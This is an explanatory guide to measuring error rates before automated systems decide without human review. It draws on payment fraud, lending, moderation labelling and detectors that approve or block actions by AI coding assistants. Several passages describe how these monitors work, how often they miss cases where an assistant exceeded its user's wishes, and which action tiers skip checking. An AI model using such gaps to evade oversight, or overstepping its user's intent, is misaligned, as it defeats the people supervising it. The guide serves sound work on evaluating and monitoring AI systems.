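# Monitoring and Error Measurement Before Automated Systems Decide Without Human Review

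## What it means for a system to decide without human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle individual cases that staff would otherwise settle. A system decides without human review when its decision takes effect without a person approving it first. Software already does this when it approves card payments or runs commands on a company's servers, largely because of volume. No bank could hire enough staff to review more than a small fraction of card payments. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which pools data reported by payment firms, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area.

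*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018), by Li, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how online payments are screened for fraud. A scoring engine turns attributes such as the price and quantity ordered into a risk score. A control engine then approves payments that score below a lower threshold, rejects those above an upper one, and sends the rest to human analysts. Fixed rules reject some obvious cases at once, and the bank that issued the card can still decline a payment the merchant has approved.

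In general terms, the decision system is whatever settles the case, which here is the control engine with its thresholds. The detector is the rule, classifier or model that flags or blocks decisions it classifies as wrong or dangerous, which here is mostly the risk score. The reviewer here is the analyst.

In payments, the decision system and the detector are so closely linked that "the fraud model" can mean either. They are easier to distinguish in Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The decision system is a language model that works through a coding task and proposes actions, such as deleting a branch of a shared code repository. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the detector is a separate classifier that reads the user's messages and the riskier proposed actions, then allows or blocks each of those actions.

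### Three arrangements for review

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. Claude Code's manual mode works roughly this way, requesting approval before it runs a command or changes a file. A second arrangement requires less review. A person sees only what the detector has flagged, such as the merchant's middle band of risk scores, and everything else takes effect without review. In a third, nobody reviews decisions beforehand, but people later audit a sample to measure errors after the decisions have taken effect.

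*Automated decision-making* (2022) compares the usual labels, human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", from the standpoints of law, economics and management. These labels fit only roughly. "Out of the loop" covers systems that act alone whether or not anybody audits them, although audits make a large difference. Claude Code's auto mode is also hard to place, but it is closer to no review than to review of flagged cases. A blocked action normally goes back to the model, which looks for another route, and Claude Code falls back on a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

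A system that has human review on paper may still decide without it in practice. Pix, the instant-payment network of Brazil's central bank, carries about 5.94 billion transfers a month, and the paying bank cannot reverse a transfer once it has settled. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for an analyst, but only for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the transfer settles by default. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this network. In a simulation with one fixed alert rule, 52% of alerts ran out of time before an analyst resolved them, so those suspicious transfers settled with no human decision. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match daily traffic cut that share to 2%.

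Requiring a person to approve every decision can also fail to provide real review. An operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "quasi-automation". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts.

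The automation rate, meaning the share of decisions a system makes alone, has to be calculated from records of what decided each case, not from the design document alone. For example, the simulator that Zeimarani and colleagues built logs whether a score rule, an analyst or an expired timer decided each transfer.

### The error measures and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all decisions that are bad before any detector acts. Recall is the share of those bad decisions that the detector catches. The miss rate, which statisticians call the false-negative rate, is the share it lets through, so recall and the miss rate add up to one. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good decisions that the detector flags or blocks. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are bad. People confuse these measures mostly because the denominators differ. The miss rate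 is calculated over bad decisions, the false-alarm rate over good ones, and precision over flagged ones.

In Anthropic's measurements, the detector missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what its user wanted, and falsely flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose that it watches a million actions and, to keep the arithmetic easy, that 100 of them are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
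|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The detector catches 83 dangerous actions and misses 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Of the roughly 4,083 flags, 83 are correct, so precision is about 2%.

Whether 2% is bad depends on the consequences of a flag. In auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the assistant retry once, and a few thousand retries in a million actions are tolerable. If a person had to read every flag at five minutes each, the 4,000 false alarms would take about 330 hours to review. In card payments, each false alarm might mean that a customer's card is refused at the till.

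The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, needs only the base rate b, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

It assumes that the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same as in testing, and that only the proportions of bad and good cases change. The table below shows the same detector, with recall of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, at other base rates. Two rows use the frequency of card fraud from the EBA and ECB, although the detector is unrelated to cards.

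| Bad decisions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Bad share of what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (in-person card payments) | 25 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.6% | 0.0005% |
| 100 (the example above) | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% | 0.0017% |
| 680 (remote card payments) | 564 | 116 | 3,997 | 12% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% | 0.17% |
| 500,000 (a half-and-half test set) | 415,000 | 85,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 15% |

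The bottom row looks like a typical laboratory result, which can overstate a detector's precision in settings where attacks or failures are rarer. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors would rank a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, however, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Similarly, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), failures made up 87% of the test runs, and precision stayed near 0.97 or above. A detector with recall of 0.632 and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did.

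Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which are traces of an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision, the share of alarms that are real, from 66% to 58%. When bad cases are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones.

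All of this depends on the base rate, which is often unknown. On Pix, customers contest 0.030% of transfers and banks accept 0.0056% as fraud, and neither figure includes fraud that victims never report. For rare events, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so this fivefold gap makes precision uncertain by about the same factor. The mix of good cases also matters. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, the 0.076 figure ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

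### Errors of the system and errors of the detector

In the worked example, the detector missed 17 of the 100 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 17%. Those 17 were among the 995,917 actions that took effect, so the error rate of the decisions that the system made alone was about 17 in a million. The two rates count the same 17 actions but differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand because their denominators differ. Someone who hears only "17% error" may wrongly think that one command in six goes wrong, and someone who hears only "17 in a million" may wrongly conclude that the detector is superb.

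Either rate can change while the other stays the same. If a better coding model proposed 10 dangerous actions per million instead of 100, the same detector would still miss 17% of them. That would be about two missed actions per million instead of 17, so the system would be ten times safer. But precision would fall to about 0.2%, so the detector would seem worse to the people handling its alarms. Conversely, a detector that misses only 5% of bad decisions still leaves 500 per million in place when 1% of decisions are bad.

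The error rate that matters for letting a system decide alone is the rate among decisions that take effect. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) defines this rate separately for each action. Among automatic approvals, it is the share of payments that turn out to be fraudulent. Among automatic blocks, it is the share of payments that were legitimate, which is one minus precision. An organisation can then set a different risk limit for each action, meaning the highest error rate it accepts among decisions the system makes alone. Neither definition uses the miss rate. Together with the base rate, the miss rate determines how many bad approvals there are, but it does not directly give the risk that an approval is wrong.

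### Why measurement comes first

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is close to useless as a measure when errors are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the million actions in the example correctly, while the detector that stops 83 dangerous actions classifies only 99.6% correctly because of its false alarms.

An average error rate can also be low while the rate for one type of decision is much higher. In 2024, 0.015% of all European card payments were fraudulent. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which were mostly online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person. A firm that planned around the overall rate and then let a system approve online payments without human review would start with more than four times the fraud it expected on those payments. Measured by value, the overall fraud rate was 0.033%, because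 the average fraudulent card payment was about twice the size of the average payment.

Evidence about whether a system decides correctly also arrives late. The gap between a decision and the moment anyone can know whether it was right is called label delay. Pix customers, for example, have 80 days to contest a transfer. Blocked payments are even harder to check, because a payment that never happened produces no complaint. Li and colleagues listed both problems, along with fraudsters changing their methods, among the reasons that risk scores mislead. Deng gives a short proof of the point about delay by imagining two worlds that agree on everything an organisation has observed up to today. Every current automated decision whose outcome is still unknown is right in one world and wrong in the other. No calculation on the observed data can tell these worlds apart, so old audits support a claim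 about today's risk only together with an assumption about how fast the risk can change. This fairly modest theorem rules out the common shortcut of treating last year's good result as standing permission to decide without review.

Even a correct and current error count is not enough to judge whether the errors are tolerable, because deleting a scratch file and deleting rows from a production database can each count as one missed action. Anthropic now makes auto mode the default for most of its individual customers, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

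Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that auditors who are used to asking staff for their reasons may find no record of reasons when software decides. They add that an organisation that never measured its human decisions may be "in the dark" about those too. Without those measurements, it has no baseline to compare the software with.

An organisation that wants to remove review therefore needs to establish what counts as a bad decision and who judges it. It needs to know how often the system makes bad decisions in each class of action it would take alone, how many of those the detector misses on real traffic, and how many good decisions the detector stops. It also needs to know whether the tests included the riskiest decisions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a coding run can pass its tests and satisfy a reviewer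 without anyone knowing whether those decisions were tested. The organisation also needs to know how human reviewers did on comparable cases and how old the evidence is. Finally, it needs to decide what error rate it will accept and who has the power to bring review back if the rate goes above that.

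## Defining an error and labelling decisions

An organisation must determine which decisions count as errors before it can calculate an error rate. It scores each decision against a reference label, which is the judgement it treats as correct. Two people who label the same decision should reach the same answer, and whether they do depends heavily on the written definition of an error.

### Writing a definition that two people apply alike

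For a lender whose software approves or refuses small personal loans, "it approved someone it shouldn't have" is a poor definition of an error, because labellers might interpret it differently. One might count every loan that the borrower failed to repay, and another only the loans that broke the lender's rules. If the lender knowingly accepts a 5% risk of default, about one in twenty of its correct approvals will still end in default, while a borrower whose income the software misread may well repay. Both defaults and rule violations are worth measuring, but under separate names, such as "default" and "rule error".

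A usable definition of a rule error might read: "The software approved the loan although the documents on file at the time showed an income below the minimum in version 14 of the lending policy, and none of the policy's listed exceptions applied." Labellers then know which documents to read and which rules to apply, and they can't use hindsight.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company ties every label to a fixed version of its content policy, because otherwise a change in the rules could look like a change in the error rate. Labels also depend on the evidence available. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content-moderation test set that pairs images with text, drops cases that nobody could decide without a user's history or account data. A company that holds such data should probably keep those cases, but it then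 has to show labellers the data the software used.

A definition also needs a category for every kind of failure that matters. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied software that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the grading form had no heading for a wrong shopping cart or a mishandled order confirmation. In 220 conversations, the grading model wrote 114 notes about those faults and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes led to a recorded failure, and the official failure rate was zero, because the pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

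Whether labellers judge single replies or whole conversations also affects which errors they find. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the software to confirm the order anyway. A labeller who reads only the last reply may find it polite and miss the error. Finding it requires comparing the allergy with the cart, so the label here needs to cover the whole conversation.

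### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and the size of an error

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate definitions and counts, partly because they harm different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that in lending a wrong approval mostly costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts an applicant who would have repaid. A lender that measures only its own losses will tend to make its software too strict.

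The two errors also differ in how hard they are to find. In content moderation, labellers can find wrong removals by checking a random sample of removed posts, but missed violations are harder to find because they are scattered among all the posts still visible. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives 1 in 1,000 as a typical frequency for them, so labellers would have to read about a thousand posts to find one.

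A plain count of errors can also rank two systems wrongly. If one version of the lending software makes 50 wrong approvals that lose €200 each, and another makes 10 that lose €5,000 each, the second version makes fewer errors but loses five times as much money.

Pinterest weights errors by how many people saw them. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) define the rate as views of violating content divided by all views. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules but draws 9,000 of the 100,000 views, the rate is 1% by posts and 9% by views. But a few heavily viewed posts can move the daily figure a lot, so a plain count is still useful for spotting frequent small faults.

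Some harms can't sensibly be priced. A dairy order for an allergic customer may lose the shop a few dollars but send the customer to hospital. It seems better to put such errors in a separate class, with its own limit, than to invent a common scale for hospital visits and late coffees.

### Cases with no agreed answer

Even careful rules don't settle every case. RuleSafe-VL has labellers mark each case as "decidable" if the rules lead to a single outcome and "underdetermined" if they don't. *Venire* (2024), a system for sending difficult moderation cases to a panel, looks at disagreement between raters instead. Participants in its study judged whether online comments broke a rule against rudeness and predicted whether at least five of six other raters would give the same answer as each other, which the study called "high consensus".

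An organisation that drops contested cases measures the error rate only on the easy ones. Suppose labellers check 1,000 decisions and find 20 clearly wrong and 30 on which they can't agree. The error rate is 2% if all the contested decisions were fine and 5% if all were wrong. With a risk limit of 3%, the 30 contested cases determine whether the system passes. An honest report gives the range and the number of contested cases. If most of the disagreements are about one clause of the policy, rewriting that clause will help more than collecting further labels. If the clause has to stay vague, those cases are good candidates for continued human review.

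### Making reference labels

Usually, two or more people label each case independently, and someone more experienced adjudicates disagreements. At Pinterest, specialists label and adjudicate a "golden set", against which the company scores its cheaper labellers.

A single reviewer is an unreliable reference. Dobi and colleagues compared the labels of one trained but non-expert reviewer, and the majority vote of three, against expert labels. The majority vote's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. An organisation that treats one reviewer's opinion as the truth will therefore record some of that reviewer's mistakes as mistakes by the software, and may miss real mistakes by the software.

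Raters also have to work without seeing each other's answers or the software's. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, the labelling form displayed a model's verdict, and the study acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. For teams whose reviewers work one after another, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest hiding the earlier result from a random half of the reviewers to see whether their labels differ from the other half's.

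In one batch of the ordering conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected defects, and a verifier instructed to refute each one confirmed 85. This check removes false alarms but can't recover a defect that no reviewer noticed, so an adjudicator should also see some of the cases that every reviewer passed.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between raters is misleading when bad decisions are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will almost always agree. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label the same 80 conversations without seeing any of the grading model's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and both flagged the same 8.

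| | Second annotator: defect | Second annotator: no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: defect | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| First annotator: no defect | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

They agreed on 8 + 64 = 72 conversations, or 90%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

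If the annotators had flagged at random at their own rates, both would have flagged (15/80) × (9/80) = 2.1% of conversations, and both would have passed (65/80) × (71/80) = 72.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.2%, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

The conventional label for a kappa of 0.61, "substantial", makes the agreement sound better than it looks in the table. The two annotators agreed on only half of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so the annotator who flagged nine conversations overlooked at least six defects. With only 80 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is also wide, from 0.33 to 0.83.

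Kappa also depends on the base rate. Two raters who each flagged one case in twenty at random would agree 90.5% of the time and have a kappa of zero. If half the cases were bad and each rater flagged half of all cases, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Comparing kappas from a balanced test set and from live traffic therefore makes little sense without the agreement tables used to calculate them.

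Kappa is most useful for finding which part of a definition is failing. Using synthetic data, Yang and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, separately for each question on a review form. Overall kappa was 0.48, but it was 0.09 for one question and 0.65 for another. A team that saw only the overall figure might have retrained its reviewers, when the more likely problem was one badly written question.

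Tian and colleagues read a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training. But high agreement doesn't show that labels are correct. When labellers agree with each other but not with the expert labels, they probably share a misunderstanding, and hiring more of them would repeat it.

### Estimating how certain a label is

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, although some are much better than others. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Facebook built to account for this. The system, whose name stands for Confidence of Labels and Raters, jointly estimates how common each label is, how often each reviewer is right on each kind of case, and the probable true label of each item. It can also use scores from machine-learning models as evidence, and it doesn't need a set of known answers. It gives more weight to reviewers whose labels fit the emerging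 consensus, updates the consensus using those weights, and repeats this many times.

A small calculation shows why the weights matter. Suppose that 5% of posts break a rule, and that two reviewers disagree about one post. The reviewer who flagged it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts. The reviewer who passed it also wrongly flags 2%, but catches only 60% of violations. If they make mistakes independently, the odds that the post is a violation are

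(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.40 / 0.98) ≈ 0.97,

which is a probability of about 49%. If the reviewer who passed it normally caught 95% of violations, the probability would be only 11%. A vote is tied in both situations, but another review is clearly worth more in the 49% case.

Facebook used CLARA in this way, asking for extra reviews only when confidence was too low. According to Facebook, this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. This saving is evidence of efficiency more than of correctness, and Facebook's published example of the trade-off between cost and accuracy used simulated true labels.

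Facebook also noticed that reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, which undermines the assumption of independence in the calculation above. Theodon, a successor developed at Meta (Facebook's parent company), tries to address this by letting each labeller's accuracy vary with the score a classifier gives the item (Nguyen, Ramakrishnan and Weinsberg, 2022, *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian Processes*). On public datasets, it predicted true labels 1–4% better than existing methods.

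Neither system is likely to detect a mistake that nearly all reviewers make, because their agreement looks like reliability. Pinterest's golden set can reveal it unless the experts make the same mistake. A sensible arrangement might use a CLARA-like model to allocate everyday reviews and a small expert-labelled set to check the whole team.

### Labels that arrive late

Some labels come from events instead of reviewers. A chargeback, for example, is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, often weeks later. Suppose a payment firm approves 100,000 payments in a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and cardholders dispute 40 of those within 30 days. The month's fraud rate will appear to be 0.04% at first and rise to 0.1% as the other disputes come in. The newest month will therefore seem to have less fraud than older ones even when the true rate hasn't changed.

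The firm can wait until the period for disputes has closed, which on Pix takes 80 days. Or it can estimate the final count by dividing the early count by the share of disputes that normally arrives in that time, here 40 / 0.4 = 100. This estimate can be wrong when the pattern of fraud changes. For example, if a new scam takes victims longer to notice, the estimate will be too low when the firm most needs it to be accurate. With either method, the firm should label a recent payment without a dispute "unknown", not "good".

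A chargeback is also only a proxy for fraud, and waiting longer doesn't close the gap between a proxy and what it stands for. Some cardholders dispute purchases they made, and others miss fraudulent charges because they never read their statements. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses the same gap in criminal justice, where researchers use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

### Labels that never arrive

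An applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it, so outcome data don't show whether the refusal was wrong. The same is true of a blocked payment. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a medical test can diagnose only the patients whom a doctor sends for it.

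Testing software on the accepted cases alone doesn't solve the problem, because someone chose those cases, perhaps for reasons nobody recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers gave biased estimates of credit models' accuracy for all applicants. Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. A more confident model always fits the visible data better, so retraining pushes the model's confidence to the maximum, and it never learns about the cases it rejects.

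Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this problem, called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose that a court randomly assigns similar defendants to two judges, and that one releases 90 out of 100 and the other 70. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known. The software selects the 20 it rates riskiest for detention, and researchers compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. This comparison doesn't require the outcome of anyone a judge detained. But the method provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't test software that is more permissive than the most lenient human.

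Later work mostly gives a range instead of a single answer. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, ask the analyst to state how much the refused cases could differ from accepted ones with the same recorded details. As a simplified example, suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 loan applications, and 40 of those borrowers default. With no assumption about the 200 refused applicants, the default rate for all 1,000 could be between 4% and 24%. If the analyst assumes that between 5% and 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the range narrows to between 5% and 7%.

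Even at the upper end of that assumption, 170 of the 200 would have repaid. Refusing them was not a rule error if the policy was to refuse anyone with a default risk above 10%, which is another reason to treat bad outcomes and broken rules separately.

When Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, some conclusions depended on how much refused applicants were assumed to differ from accepted ones. A credit score that seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes might not be if the difference was large enough. The method also shows how large the difference would have to be, so people who know the business can argue about whether it is plausible.

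A randomised trial narrows the range further. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised whether a judge saw recommendations from a risk-assessment tool. This design gives an exact comparison of the judge's accuracy with and without the tool, but only a range for the tool's accuracy when it decides alone. D'Amour explains that, with data from a single group of human decisions, the width of the range depends on the cases that people refused and the software would accept. If the lending software would approve 60 of the 200 refused applicants, anywhere from 0 to 60 of them could default. Combining both arms of a trial leaves fewer such unknowns than comparing the software with only the most lenient human, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did.

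*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which an exact answer is possible. The recorded data must account for any link between being refused and the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. Automation makes the first condition easier to meet, because the lender has a record of all the data its software used but never has one of a loan officer's impressions. It makes the second harder, because software with a fixed threshold gives applicants below it no chance of approval. The direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applications that the software would refuse, and to accept the losses in order to measure its errors. That is reasonable for small loans but plainly unacceptable for commands that might delete a database.

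### Why appeals give the wrong error rate

Appeals provide labels for refusals, but only for the applicants who appeal. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications and 500 of those refusals are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. Suppose also that 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 2% of the others appeal, and that the appeals team always decides correctly.

| | Refused | Appealed | Overturned |
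|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct refusals | 9,500 | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 100 |

The lender overturns 34% of appeals (100 of 290) but only 1% of all refusals. A critic might quote the first figure and the lender the second, but neither is close to the actual error rate of 5%. If the lender makes the appeal form harder to find and half as many people use it, overturned refusals fall to 0.5% of the total, although the software makes as many mistakes as before.

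Appeals also distort comparisons between groups. If 40% of wrongly refused applicants appeal in one group and 10% in another, the error rate will look four times as high in the first group even if the true rates are equal. Appeals miss wrong approvals, because approved applicants have no reason to appeal. Some appeals succeed because the applicant sends a new document, so the original refusal may have been correct on the evidence available at the time.

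User reports have similar faults. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and their sampled measure of views of violating content, and noted that people may not report content they went looking for. Appeals and reports are still a good way to discover new kinds of error, but they can't replace labels on a random sample.

### Language models as labellers

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so organisations increasingly use language models for it. Pinterest has used models to label a daily sample of its content for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as a human-only process and is about 15 times faster. Specialists review the prompts, and people relabel a random part of the sample to check the models.

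Recall depends heavily on the choice of model. In one policy area, it ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's (Claude Opus 4.6) to 4 points above (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A majority vote of three model calls came within 1.8 points of the reviewer's F1 score in that area and 0.6 points in another. Newer models have since replaced these, but the differences show why Pinterest retests its labeller at every model update. Without that test, a new model could change the measured error rate even if the decisions stayed the same.

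When related models make the decisions and label them, they may share blind spots, so the labels may miss some errors. In the study of product recommendations, the labelling model came from the same company as one of the four systems it judged. It was, if anything, stricter on that company's output, but the comparison covered only 14 items. Human labels on some of the same cases can guard against this problem and be used to correct the labelling model's count of errors.

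#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, another name for recall. Let c be its specificity, the share of good decisions that it passes, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. If π is the true share of bad decisions, the share p that the judge flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

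p = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives p − (1 − c) = (s + c − 1) × π, and therefore

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The formula only makes sense if the judge flags bad decisions more often than good ones, so that the denominator is positive.

Suppose a model judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.5% of decisions. The true error rate is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. In 100,000 decisions, about 562 are bad. The judge correctly flags 506 of them but also flags 994 good ones. About two thirds of the 1,500 flagged decisions are therefore good, and the uncorrected rate of 1.5% is about 2.7 times the true rate.

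The result depends heavily on the specificity, as the next table shows. Sensitivity stays at 90% and the judge still flags 1.5%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.56% |
| 99.5% | 1.12% |
| 99.0% | 0.56% |
| 98.5% | 0% |
| 98.0% | −0.57% |

A mistake of half a percentage point in the specificity either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. A mistake of ten points in the sensitivity, 80% instead of 90%, only raises the estimate from 0.56% to 0.63%. As in Axelsson's intrusion example, the false-alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and here it is two thirds of the measured rate.

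Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labels. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 decisions that people have labelled good, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 38,000 labelled good decisions.

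At that point, the model judge may not be useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. The judge helps most when about half the cases are bad. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives the corrected estimate more than twice the variance of the direct one, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of decisions. None of the seven judges tested beat direct human labelling on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but one did on an easier benchmark.

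Published uses of the correction show that it can be calibrated on very few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. It estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 pairs, three of which the model got wrong, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the study set the estimate to zero. Such a zero is much weaker evidence than finding no errors, because it means only that the rate can't be distinguished from the model's false alarms. In the product recommendation study, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

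When the judge flags nothing, the formula cannot correct for the defects it missed, because with p = 0 the result is zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. In one batch of 100 ordering conversations, the pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, while people found 23 defects.

Another way to combine the two kinds of label is to take the judge's rate on all decisions and add the average difference between human and judge labels on a random sample. If the judge flags 1.5% of all decisions, but flags 0.9 percentage points more than people do in the sample, the estimate is 0.6%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found refined versions of this method more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues argue, in effect, that the method becomes biased when bad decisions are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the traffic. That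 difference does not bias Rogan–Gladen, so an organisation can fill its calibration set with known bad cases and still use the results.

The correction tolerates the difference only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Common practice assumes they do, which Fiedler (2026) disputes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He had model judges grade two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one calibration for both models can turn a real improvement into a confident finding of decline, as it did in one of his comparisons.

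Suppose an organisation calibrates a judge on its old decision software and then uses it to check whether the new version is better. The new version may make subtler mistakes that the judge catches less often, so the corrected error rate could fall even if the true rate had risen. Only fresh human labels on the new version's decisions can show whether this has happened.

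## Designing the detector that stands in for the reviewer

A detector that replaces a reviewer has to evaluate each decision before it takes effect, usually within seconds and using only the information available at that moment, whereas a model that labels decisions for an audit can run overnight. The detector's designers choose which decisions it checks, what information it receives, how many stages it has, how suspicious a decision must look before it is blocked, and what happens next.

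Two detectors for coding assistants are useful examples of these choices because their makers published the designs and some error rates. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its own coding assistant, Codex, a month later. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenAI system. Both detectors replace a person who would otherwise approve or refuse individual actions while the assistant works.

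### Which decisions skip the detector

Auto mode sorts the assistant's actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, plus any that the user has permitted with a standing rule. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, where a person can inspect the changes later using version control (software that records earlier versions of files). The classifier doesn't check actions in either of these tiers. The third contains everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier checks each of these actions before the action runs.

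Skipping the check on some decisions saves time and computing, but it can lower recall. If a detector catches 90% of the bad decisions it checks, and a fifth of all bad decisions never reach it, it catches only 72% of the total (0.9 × 0.8). A test that uses only checked decisions would still measure recall as 90%.

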